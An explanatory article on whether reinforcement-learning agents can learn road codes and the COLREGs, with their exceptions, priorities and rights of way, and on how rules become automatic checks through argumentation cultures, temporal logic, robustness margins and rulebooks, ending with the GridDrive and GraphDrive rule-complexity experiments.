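# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents follow road and sea navigation rules with exceptions, priorities and penalties

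## What makes road and sea rules hard for a learning agent?

Drivers follow road codes to avoid collisions, and mariners follow the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). Both contain general duties, such as stopping at a red light or keeping clear of a vessel ahead, as well as exceptions and provisions on which rule or road user takes priority. Researchers have written parts of these codes into simulators in which a computer program learns to steer by trial and error, gaining points for progress and losing points for violations. The program's total score does not show whether it has learned the rules and their exceptions or only a way of driving that avoids most of the penalties.

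### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error to maximise the total reward it collects. Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021) describe the usual set-up in *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*. At each time step, the agent observes a state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The agent's policy maps states to actions, normally by giving a probability for each available action. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches a terminal state, and one such run is called an episode.

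The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms also estimate the action value Q(s, a), which is the average return the agent would get if it took action a in state s and then followed its policy. Learning consists largely of correcting these estimates after each experience and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimated values.

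A penalty in this scheme is a negative reward. In one of the simulators that Sovrano and colleagues built, a vehicle moves over a grid of road cells, each with its own speed limit. Entering a new cell at a lawful speed earns a reward between 0 and 1 that grows with the speed, and returning to an old cell earns nothing. Speeding earns −1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode can matter more than the −1 because the agent loses all later rewards. If there are always new cells to enter, an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with γ = 0.9 has an expected return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If it speeds at the next step, its return is −1 instead.

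The agent observes the properties of its own vehicle and of the neighbouring roads, then receives a numerical reward, but it is never told the rule. A person who is told that school roads have a low speed limit can apply this to a school road she has never seen. The agent has to infer the limit from rewards, and it can do so only for situations it has met or similar ones.

### Exceptions, priorities and rights of way

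People often use "hierarchy" to mean one of three different structures in traffic rules, and an agent has to learn each from different experiences.

An exception removes a duty. Drivers must stop at a red light, but an ambulance driver on an emergency call may pass it. At sea, Rule 10 of the COLREGs requires vessels using a traffic separation scheme, a system of one-way shipping lanes, to follow the direction of their lane. A vessel laying a submarine cable there, and unable to manoeuvre freely because of the work, is exempt from Rule 10 "to the extent necessary to carry out the operation", according to the Government of Canada's *Collision Regulations*, which reproduce the convention with some Canadian additions.

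A priority between rules determines which one to follow when it is impossible to obey both. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind it with the siren on. The driver should make way, but should also stay behind the line. British guidance puts the light first. Under The Highway Code's *Emergency and incident support vehicles*, drivers should let the ambulance pass "while complying with all traffic signs". SECAmb, an NHS ambulance trust, gives the same answer in *Be Blue Light Aware*, although it also reminds drivers that obstructing an emergency vehicle is an offence. In South Australia, by contrast, a driver may pull into the junction on red if that is the only option and it is safe, according to the motoring club RAA's *Can I run a red to save a life?*. An agent that has perfectly learned the priority used in one place would break the law, or block an ambulance,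 in the other.

Rules at sea can conflict in the same way. Under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel, and under Rule 13 an overtaking vessel keeps out of the way of the one ahead. When a yacht under sail overtakes a slow motor vessel, Rule 18 alone would require the motor vessel to keep clear, while Rule 13 requires the yacht to do so. The yacht must keep clear, because Rule 13 applies "notwithstanding" the other steering rules and Rule 18 makes an exception for it.

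A right of way sets an order of priority among road users or vessels, even where no rule has an exception and no two rules conflict. Under Rule 170 of the Highway Code, a driver turning into a side road should give way to a pedestrian who is crossing it. Sartor and Wyner (2025) use this rule as one of their examples in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* and translate it into a computer-readable form. At sea, a motor vessel keeps out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing.

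People probably confuse exceptions and priorities because an ambulance can have both. With its siren on, it is exempt from the red light and has right of way over the cars in front. An agent driving the ambulance has to learn that it no longer needs to stop at the light. An agent driving one of the cars has to learn to move over, which takes experience of quite different states, in which another vehicle is the ambulance. Success at one task is therefore no evidence of success at the other.

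### What an emergency vehicle may do

Under the Government of Quebec's *Traffic rules for emergency vehicles*, drivers of emergency vehicles may disregard certain rules only if they are performing official duties, their lights or siren are on because the circumstances call for them, and the manoeuvre is safe. They may then disregard traffic lights and other signs, speed limits, road markings and the duty to signal a turn. They may also make some manoeuvres that are normally illegal, including weaving through traffic, passing on the right, and using the oncoming lane to get through an intersection. Police vehicles, ambulances and fire trucks may drive in reserved lanes at all times, so even within one code, a single vehicle's exemptions do not all depend on the same conditions.

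The same lights and siren oblige other drivers in Quebec to slow down, move as far to the right as possible and stop when required. The Government of Quebec's *Police powers and duties* traces this duty to articles 406 and 406.1 of the Highway Safety Code and warns that drivers who neglect it may get a ticket.

Other jurisdictions set different conditions for passing a red light. In Great Britain, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* lifts the ordinary ban on crossing the stop line when a vehicle is being used for ambulance, fire, police or certain other purposes and stopping would be likely to hinder that purpose. The vehicle must still not cross in a way that is likely to endanger anyone, or to make another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident. A simulator's reward for an exempt vehicle at a red light must therefore account for the effect on surrounding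 traffic, rather than simply switch off the penalty.

American states add steps that a driver must take before using an exemption. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Operation of emergency vehicles*, an ambulance driver in an emergency may go through a red signal only after a full stop, and then with caution, unless a police officer at the junction directs otherwise. The exemption has its own exception, since the driver must still obey the ordinary rule on approaching a stopped school bus with flashing red lamps. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Emergency Vehicles* (2023), the driver only has to slow down as much as safety requires, if the siren is sounding and the red lights are on. A police vehicle on an emergency call needs only one of the two signals. The privileges apply only while the vehicle is answering an emergency call or pursuing a suspect.

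None of this can be assumed to apply on the water. On United States inland waters, a vessel engaged in firefighting, medical assistance or rescue may show an alternating red and yellow light, but under the rules compiled in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, this light "conveys no special privilege". The crew must follow the navigation rules like everyone else.

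### The collision regulations at sea

The COLREGs took effect on 15 July 1977 and apply on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. The rules for vessels in sight of one another matter most for learning agents. In the Government of Canada's text, these rules first classify encounters by geometry.

Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from a vessel's side. At night, the approaching crew would see the other's white sternlight but neither of its coloured sidelights. The overtaking vessel must keep clear, and a crew unsure whether its vessel is overtaking must assume that it is. Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on, or nearly so, with a risk of collision must each turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When two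 power-driven vessels are on crossing courses, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other.

Rule 13 is particularly hard for an agent because a vessel's duty can depend on how the encounter began. Once a vessel has begun to overtake, it must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear", and a later change in bearing does not turn the encounter into a crossing. For example, motor vessel A may have come up from behind on the starboard side of motor vessel B and now be roughly level with B, on a converging course. If A had arrived from the side, B would have to give way because A is on its starboard side, but since A came from astern, A must give way. The positions, courses and speeds can be identical in both cases, so an agent that observes only those quantities cannot tell which duty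 it has, however long it trains, unless the designer adds some memory of how the encounter started.

Rules 16 and 17 assign different duties to the two vessels in overtaking and crossing encounters. The give-way vessel takes "early and substantial action" to keep well clear. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other crew to notice readily, rather than a series of small corrections. The stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed so that its path is predictable to the give-way vessel's crew.

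This duty to hold on lasts only until it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. The stand-on vessel may then manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but in a crossing between power-driven vessels it should not, where circumstances allow, turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, the stand-on vessel must act. The give-way vessel keeps its own duty throughout. The same turn by the stand-on vessel is therefore a violation at first, then permitted, then required. Rule 17 gives no distance or time for either change, so a simulator's designer has to choose the thresholds.

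Rule 18 adds an order of priority among types of vessel. A power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel, and both keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing. All three keep out of the way of a vessel whose work restricts its ability to manoeuvre, such as a dredger, and of a vessel "not under command", which cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of some exceptional circumstance. A fishing vessel must do this only "so far as possible". These categories depend more on what a vessel is doing than on its hull, so an agent cannot tell from a yacht's shape alone what duty it has towards it. A yacht with its engine running is a power-driven vessel even with the sails up, and a boat fishing with trolling lines does not count as engaged in fishing, because the lines do not hamper its steering.

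The order of priority also changes with location. In a narrow channel, Rule 9 forbids a fishing vessel to impede any other vessel navigating there. This does not fully reverse Rule 18, because under Rule 8 the vessel that must not be impeded remains fully bound by the steering rules once the two approach each other with a risk of collision. If fog or heavy rain prevents the vessels from seeing each other, the give-way and stand-on duties no longer apply. Rule 19 instead requires every vessel to proceed at a safe speed, and any vessel that detects a developing danger by radar alone to take avoiding action in ample time.

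Rule 2 applies to all of these. Crews must take account of special circumstances, including what each vessel can do, and may have to depart from the rules when that is "necessary to avoid immediate danger". They are also responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires, so literal obedience is not a complete defence. Unlike the cable-layer's exemption in Rule 10, the departure clause does not list the cases it covers. Crews must judge whether the danger is immediate and whether departing from the rules is necessary to avoid it.

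Road law is similarly open-ended. Sartor and Wyner distinguish hard constraints and explicit exceptions from mere reasons for violating a rule, and they argue that nobody can list every abnormal situation in which a violation would be excusable. One of their examples is a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. Under the British guidance above, that driver has no exemption, only a mitigating circumstance to put before a police officer or a judge. A simulator with a single penalty for "crossed on red" cannot represent the difference between an exemption and a mitigating circumstance unless its designer adds it.

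### Why experience is a poor teacher of exceptions

Exceptions are rare. Sovrano and colleagues note that dense rulesets produce many unusual cases and that it is hard to generate experience varied enough to cover them. The shortage also tends to persist, because an agent that has learned to stop at red lights seldom crosses one and so seldom finds out when crossing would have brought no penalty. It also receives no penalty for stopping needlessly, which might have alerted it to the exception. A designer can replay the unusual cases more often during training, but Sovrano and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on them may lead the agent to work on the exceptions before the common tasks and so slow its progress towards a good policy.

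Exceptions also depend on several facts together. Under the Massachusetts rule, an ambulance driver may pass a red light only if the ambulance is on an emergency run, has come to a full stop and can proceed safely, and no officer is directing it otherwise. Together with whether the vehicle is an ambulance, these conditions make five yes-or-no facts, and only one of their 32 combinations lets an ambulance driver pass. An agent generalises across similar states, and an ambulance returning to the garage is nearly identical to one carrying a patient. The speed limits in the simulators of Sovrano and colleagues also depend on combinations of facts, including road type, roadworks, accidents, weather and the kind of vehicle.

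Even an agent that meets the exception often enough to learn it gains little from using it. For the earlier agent, lawful driving is worth 5. If stopping at a red light delays it by one step without reward, stopping is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An exempt agent that stops anyway loses 0.5. An agent that is not exempt and crosses gets −1 instead of 4.5, a loss of 5.5. Now suppose the agent is exempt at one red light in a hundred. If it always stops, it gives up an average of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per light, too little to notice in the ordinary noise of training. If it uses every exemption but also wrongly claims one at more than about one in 1,100 ordinary lights, it earns less than if it always stopped. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance appears wherever exempt cases are few and the penalty is large compared with the delay. A missed exception, in which an exempt agent behaves as if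 bound, then reduces return much less than a false exception, in which a bound agent behaves as if exempt. An agent that maximises return will therefore lean towards missing exceptions. The patient in the ambulance affects this calculation only if the designer penalises the delay.

Not all departures from the rules at sea fit this pattern. A stand-on vessel that keeps holding its course when the other vessel fails to give way will collide, and every sensible reward scheme punishes collisions heavily. One difficulty is that the agent needs to meet vessels that fail to give way, and a simulator in which all traffic follows the rules contains none. Another is that the agent's behavior can be hard to interpret. An agent that swerves at the last moment may have learned the stages of Rule 17, or it may have learned only to avoid ships that come too close. The second kind of agent would probably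 also swerve too early, while it still had a duty to keep its course and speed, and only an encounter in which the other vessel does give way would reveal the mistake.

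## How are written rules turned into automatic checks?

A simulator can penalise only the violations that its code detects, so its designer has to rewrite each rule as a calculation on things the simulator tracks, such as the colour of a light, the position of a stop line and the speed of a vehicle. Researchers have used cultures to settle disputes between two road users through an exchange of arguments, temporal logic to describe which courses of events comply with a rule, and rulebooks to rank rules that a driver cannot always obey together.

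An ambulance at a red light makes a good test case for each of them. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, propose a restricted form of English as a halfway stage between legal text and code. It follows the pattern IF, MUST, UNLESS, so a simple version of the rule would read:

IF the light is red, you MUST stay behind the stop line, UNLESS you are driving an ambulance on an emergency call.

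Real codes put more conditions on the exemption, such as the full stop that Massachusetts requires, but this version already has a condition, a duty and an exception.

### Cultures

*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) builds on abstract argumentation, a branch of logic in which only the attacks between arguments matter, not their content. An argument is acceptable if, for every argument that attacks it, another argument, called a defender, attacks the attacker.

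All agents share a culture, which is a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them. At least one argument must be a proposition, a claim to something two agents both want, such as the same piece of road. Every argument has a verifier function, a small program that returns true or false for a given agent in a given situation. An agent may use an argument only if its verifier returns true. Propositions are exempt because they are requests rather than statements of fact.

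Raymond and colleagues describe a junction where vehicle A enters on green and is about to collide with vehicle B, which has run a red light. As a culture, the case needs three arguments:

- *m*: "I have right of way" (the proposition)
- *r*: "You crossed on red"
- *e*: "I am an ambulance on an emergency call"

B opens with argument *m*. The verifier for *r* checks B's light and returns true, so A replies with *r*, which attacks *m*. If B is an ambulance on a call, it can answer with *e*, which attacks *r*. A has no argument that attacks *e*, so B has right of way. If B is an ambulance returning to the garage, the verifier for *e* returns false, so B cannot use *e* and A wins.

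The agents take turns, and each move must attack the previous one. No agent may repeat a move, use an argument that attacks itself, or use one that an earlier move attacks. The first agent without a legal reply loses.

In Great Britain, B should lose even if it is on a call, because its crossing forces A to brake or swerve. The designer can add this condition with a fourth argument, "You are forcing me to brake", which attacks *e*. The other arguments and their verifiers stay as they are.

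Attacks between arguments can also rank road users. Raymond and colleagues give a culture with the proposition "I have right of way" and two arguments that attack it, "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire rescue truck". The ambulance argument also attacks the fire-truck argument, so ambulances go first. If a fire crew claims right of way against an ambulance, the ambulance crew responds with its argument and the fire crew has no answer. If the ambulance crew makes the claim, the fire crew can object, but the ambulance argument defeats the objection. Reversing the attack between the two vehicle arguments puts fire trucks first.

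When two ambulances meet under the small culture, the one that claims right of way loses, because the other replies "I am an ambulance" and no argument attacks that reply. Between two ordinary cars, the one that makes the claim wins, because the other has no true argument to reply with. Verifiers that compare both parties avoid the ambulance problem. In a game that Raymond and colleagues designed, for example, an agent can appeal to its rank only if it outranks its opponent.

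A verifier also relies on what one agent knows. Raymond and colleagues stress that an argument can pass the check and still be false if the agent is mistaken about the world. For example, an ambulance whose software wrongly records an open emergency call would win the dispute at the junction.

The game, Busy Barracks, tested how well people cope with such rulesets. The player moves a military official across a grid shared with eight software agents, starting with 50 units of fuel. The player loses one unit for each move or wait, five for each collision, and one for every ten seconds that pass. When the player's path conflicts with an agent's, a dialogue runs in the background, and its result determines whether the agent gives way. The player has to work out the same result from a printed sheet of rules.

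The easy ruleset has two rules. The agent with the higher rank goes first, but an agent with a task goes before an agent without one, whatever their ranks. The medium ruleset has four rules, and the hard one has nine. In every version, four of the eight agents have right of way over the player, and the map is the same.

Thirty-five students and staff took part, 11 with the easy ruleset and 12 with each of the others. Each person played one round with hints and one without, in alternating order. Each hint gave the winning argument from the dialogue and one losing argument. Hints improved scores more under the hard ruleset than under the easy one (p = 0.0004, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance) or the medium one (p = 0.015). The easy and medium groups did not differ clearly (p = 0.15). Collisions followed the same pattern. Time did not differ across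 the three groups overall (p = 0.16), although a direct comparison of easy and hard favoured the hard group (p = 0.04). With only two rules, people scored better without hints (p = 0.03).

In interviews, six of the 11 players with the easy ruleset said the hints were not useful, while nine of the 12 with the hard ruleset said they mainly relied on them. The groups were small and Raymond and colleagues ran many comparisons, so results with p-values near 0.05 are weak evidence. The evidence for a difference between two rules and nine is much stronger. These players had the rules in front of them, but an agent trained by reward does not. Sovrano and colleagues later built driving environments based on cultures to study that harder case.

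### Temporal logic

The dialogue at the junction produces a winner, but no measure of how badly the loser broke the rule. It also concerns one moment, while many duties extend over time. Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions over time. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use it to formalise parts of the COLREGs, with these operators:

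- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds at every future time step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at one or more future time steps.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if φ holds at every step until ψ holds.

A subscript restricts an operator to a period, so F with the subscript [0, 3] means "at some point in the next three seconds" if the unit is seconds. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the red-light rule becomes:

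G((red ∧ ¬exempt) → ¬cross)

Here *exempt* is true for an ambulance on an emergency call. At every step, if the light is red and the vehicle is not exempt, it must not cross the line. For an exempt vehicle the "if" part is false, so the formula holds whatever the driver does.

The full stop in Massachusetts needs "until":

G((arrive ∧ red ∧ exempt) → (¬cross U (stopped ∨ green)))

An exempt ambulance that arrives at a red light must not cross until it has stopped or the light has turned green. *Arrive* has to be true only at the single step when the ambulance reaches a set distance from the line, for example ten metres. If the designer used "is near the line" instead, "always" would impose the duty again at every step near the line, and an ambulance that stopped properly and then moved off would break the rule by not stopping a second time.

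Published formulas contain similar traps. Article 38 of China's traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light but lets those turning right pass if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. *LawBreaker* (2022) introduced a language for specifying such laws, and *REDriver* (2024) uses it to enforce them while a vehicle is driving. The formula for the red light says that if the light is red and the stop line or junction is less than 2 distance units away, the speed of a vehicle that is not turning right must fall below 0.5 within three seconds. If the vehicle is turning right and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 units, its speed must exceed 0.5 within two seconds.

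This formula differs from the law in several ways. It doesn't cover crossing the line, so a car that ran the light and stopped in the middle of the junction two seconds later would satisfy it. The law allows vehicles turning right to pass, but the formula requires them to move. If a pedestrian with priority is nearby, neither part of the formula applies to a car turning right, so driving at the pedestrian would not count as a violation. Formulas for other articles might catch that, but an agent penalised on this one alone would learn a rule that differs from the law.

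The formal language in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) also has a "since" operator for conditions that depend on the past. It could express the overtaking rule at sea, under which a vessel's duty can depend on how the encounter began. An agent with no memory of how the encounter began would still receive penalties it could not predict.

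#### Robustness

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, can also measure how well a rule is met. This measure, called robustness, is a margin that is positive when the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative when it breaks it (*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

The margin for "speed below 50" is 50 minus the speed. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "until", each moment at which the second condition could take over gets a value, which is the smaller of the second condition's margin at that moment and the first condition's smallest margin up to then. "Until" takes the largest of these values.

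For the red light, let *d* be the distance in metres from the front of the vehicle to the stop line, positive before the line and negative beyond it. The rule "if red and not exempt, stay behind the line" is equivalent to:

G(¬red ∨ exempt ∨ d > 0)

"Red" and "exempt" are either true or false, so they have no natural margin, but one can assign +∞ to true and −∞ to false. If a car stops 0.8 metres short of the line at a red light, its robustness is 0.8. If an ambulance returning to the garage stops 1.5 metres beyond the line, its robustness is −1.5. An ambulance on a call is exempt, so its robustness is +∞ whether it waits or crosses.

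A graded margin can be useful in training because it distinguishes small violations from large ones, but its size may have little to do with how serious the offence is. If the ambulance returning to the garage drives 30 metres through an empty junction before the light changes, it gets −30, twenty times worse than the −1.5 for stopping 1.5 metres over the line in front of a cyclist. Because "always" takes the smallest margin, robustness also ignores duration. A driver who exceeds the limit by 10 km/h for one second gets the same value as one who does so for an hour.

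In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving agents, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) measured how far a car had left the drivable area using the area of the car that was outside it. This number stops growing once the whole car is outside, so they added the square of the car's distance from the drivable area.

### Rulebooks

A driver waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind must stay behind the line and also make way. If a designer joins these duties with "and" in one formula, and the driver has no room to move aside without crossing the line, both staying and moving violate the formula. The formula does not specify which violation is preferable.

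Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to turn written rules into automatic checks. Their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, defines a rule as a function that assigns a violation score to a course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road. The score is zero for full compliance and positive otherwise. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, or multiply that count by the largest amount by which the car exceeded it.

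A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a ranking that may put two rules on the same level or leave them unranked relative to each other. One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if every rule that x violates more than y does is outranked by some rule that y violates more than x does. If the rules form a single line from highest to lowest, this means comparing violations of the top rule first and moving down only when there is a tie.

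For the driver at a red light in front of the ambulance, a British rulebook would rank obeying the light above making way, while a South Australian one would sometimes rank making way higher. A violation score for each rule and a ranking of the two rules are enough to describe the choice.

The ambulance itself can be treated in two ways. Suppose a rulebook contains only the rules "do not delay the patient" and "do not cross on red", and the scores are as follows:

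| What the ambulance does | Delay to the patient | Red-light score with an exemption | Red-light score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for green | 40 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Stops, then crosses on red | 5 seconds | 0 | 1 |

If the red-light rule includes the exemption, crossing is better whichever rule ranks higher, because it reduces the delay and violates nothing. Without the exemption, the ambulance should cross only if the delay rule ranks higher, and crossing still counts as a violation of the red-light rule.

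The two versions can also lead to different driving. Suppose two routes are equally fast, but only one has a red light. An ambulance exempt from the red-light rule has no reason to prefer either route, while one that ranks the rule below avoiding delay should take the route without the light. If that ranking is strict, though, saving one second would justify running any number of red lights.

In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding the collision has higher priority, so the car crosses the line and violates the lower-ranked rule. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes such a ranking as effectively creating an exception. The ranking acts as an exception when the car chooses a manoeuvre, but the crossing is still recorded as a violation.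 The same survey describes an approach by Manas and Paschke that writes exceptions into the rules. A base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a further layer permits crossing it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle.

Chang and colleagues treat an ambulance on duty as a change of priority. They suggest that progress towards the destination may then rank above rules such as staying on the correct side of the road. They also use the ranking to calculate a single error value, which is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together.

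Suppose the ambulance's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay on the correct side, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If traffic blocks its lane, waiting gives an error value of 2, and getting through on the wrong side gives 1. Using the wrong side is therefore the better choice, but it still counts as a violation. At an intersection in Quebec, where the law allows this manoeuvre, the score would record a violation even though the ambulance had broken no law.

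In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) reduce the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth of its normal size when an obstacle blocks the way. German law permits crossing the solid line in this situation, but their agent still receives this smaller penalty for doing so.

Ranking rules can create a true exemption in other systems. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes work that expresses Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which one rule can defeat another. If "an ambulance on a call may pass" ranks above "stop at a red light", the red-light rule no longer requires that ambulance to stop. The same ambulance may therefore count as breaking a rule in one paper but not in another, even if both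 report a "rule hierarchy".

How a designer divides and ranks rules can change what a car does. Censi and colleagues fed a planning system false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a crash. With one rule against all collisions, the system swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because this left more distance for braking. They then split the rule so that avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others. With this change, the system kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

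Rulebooks also get large. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Chang and colleagues calculated that their 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. Rulebooks can leave some pairs of rules unranked, which Censi and colleagues consider an advantage because it leaves developers free to choose. Adding up rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning removes that freedom, because any two returns can be compared.

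### What translation leaves out

Legal texts rely on the reader's judgement. Irvine and colleagues list phrases from road rules that a machine cannot apply as they stand, including "slow down", "when it is safe to do so" and "only when necessary". Their structured English does not remove the problem, because a rule written in it can still require a driver to "be aware that" visibility is poor, and no test can verify awareness.

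A designer may replace a vague duty with something much weaker. The COLREGs require a safe speed, which depends on visibility and traffic, among other things. Krasowski and Althoff formalise it as a maximum speed. Their simulated vessel cannot exceed that speed, so they leave the rule out of their rulebook. This is reasonable for a study of collision avoidance on the open sea, but it means that no speed the vessel can reach counts as unsafe. The agent's record of compliance therefore does not show whether it would keep a safe speed.

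Other phrases become thresholds. Krasowski and Althoff have to set a reaction time, after which an encounter counts as persistent, and a time for the manoeuvre. A stricter value would turn some compliant runs into violations even if the agent behaved the same way.

Chang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using people's comparisons of possible trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. Their rulebook agreed with the human preference in about 81% of comparisons. They then changed the test for the correct side of the road so that only the centre of the car, not the whole car, had to be on that side. This reversed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and reduced agreement to 79%. In another variant, they used the car's heading instead of its future path to decide which vehicles were in front or to the side. Only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule decided the result in 251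 comparisons. The second change therefore matters more than the first for identifying which rule an agent broke.

Court decisions can narrow the choices involved in turning a written rule into a check. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues based their German motorway rules on court rulings, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the national regulations. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found the German rules for junctions too ambiguous to use directly.

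Designers can also use recorded traffic as a guide, though this is riskier. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports gaps in the definitions of German rules for dual carriageways and fills them partly by adjusting its conditions to real driving data. The drivers in the data still violated the formal rules to varying degrees. They may have been breaking the law, or the formulas may have been too strict, and the data alone cannot show which. If a designer loosens a threshold until most drivers comply, the formula describes how people usually drive rather than what the law requires.

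Responsibility is also easily lost when a rule becomes a distance threshold, because the threshold doesn't record who closed the gap. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians walk up close to a car. The clearance rule counts this as a violation by the car, so the rulebook favours swerving away. Most human judges preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

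The law itself may leave a case unresolved. The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of vessels. When three vessels meet, one may have to keep its course and speed for the second and turn away from the third. Krasowski and Althoff note that the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve this conflict, so they restrict their study to two vessels. Even with two, they found no definition of minimising the risk in an emergency. They designed their own emergency manoeuvres, but acknowledge that they cannot verify that these minimise the risk.

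## What happened when agents were trained on road rules of rising complexity?

Sovrano and colleagues turned speed limits into automatic checks and added rules to see how much harder the task became for a learning agent. They built two driving simulators, GridDrive and GraphDrive, and wrote three rulesets of increasing complexity as cultures, the networks of competing arguments that Raymond and colleagues devised. They also tested a training method that sorts an agent's experience by the reason for each reward. The method raised scores on most of the tasks, but the scores do not show which rules the agents learned.

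### The two simulators

GridDrive is the 15-by-15 grid of road cells from the earlier speeding example. Each cell has a base type, such as motorway, school road or city street, and the vehicle may be, for example, an emergency, civilian or work vehicle. The culture sets a strict speed limit based on these properties and any roadworks, accident or bad weather. At every step the agent chooses one of four directions and a speed above 0 and up to 12, which gives 48 possible actions if speeds are whole numbers.

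The agent observes the properties of its vehicle and of the neighbouring cells, its coordinates and a record of the cells it has visited. These observations include everything that determines the speed limit in the next cell, so GridDrive avoids the memory problem of the overtaking rule at sea.

GraphDrive replaces the grid with a network of roads that meet only at junctions. The vehicle starts at a junction and moves through continuous space. The agent sets a steering angle of up to 45 degrees either way and an acceleration between −7 and 1 metres per second squared. It observes the vehicle's properties, position, speed and heading, its distance from the road, whether it is at a junction and how many junctions it has visited. It also observes the properties of the nearest road and the roads that leave the next junction. The agent has to learn to steer and brake as well as to obey the limits,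 so bad steering alone can cause a low score.

Sovrano and colleagues gave GraphDrive two reward schemes, a dense one with frequent rewards and a sparse one with few:

| Event | GridDrive | GraphDrive, dense | GraphDrive, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the speed limit | −1, episode ends | −1, episode ends | −1, episode ends |
| Leaving the road, or making a U-turn outside a junction | – | −1, episode ends | −1, episode ends |
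| Driving lawfully on a new cell or road | The speed, scaled to between 0 and 1 | The speed, scaled to between 0 and 1, in every frame | 0 |
| Driving lawfully on a cell or road visited before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a new junction | – | 0 | 1 |

GridDrive and GraphDrive reward speed differently. In GridDrive, each cell takes one step at any speed, so entering a cell at half speed halves the reward from it. In GraphDrive, a vehicle at half speed earns half as much per frame but spends twice as many frames on the road, so its total reward is roughly proportional to the length of new road it covers. Slow driving there reduces the agent's reward only because later rewards count for less and each episode has a maximum number of steps.

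Under the sparse scheme, the agent earns a reward only after driving to a new junction without a mistake, which an untrained agent will rarely do by chance.

Each episode starts with random roads and a vehicle with random properties, so the agent cannot memorise a map. The episode ends when the agent breaks the rules or reaches the maximum number of steps.

### The three rulesets

The rulesets differ in how many properties matter and in how many distinct explanations the culture can give for a reward:

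| Ruleset | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 |

Even if every property had only two values, Easy would have 8 combinations, Medium 128 and Hard 32,768. The number of explanations grows much more slowly, from 5 to 20, so a typical explanation under the Hard ruleset must cover many combinations. An agent that worked out the rules would have far less to learn than one that learned each combination separately.

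Each ruleset can govern GridDrive, GraphDrive with dense rewards and GraphDrive with sparse rewards, which makes nine tasks.

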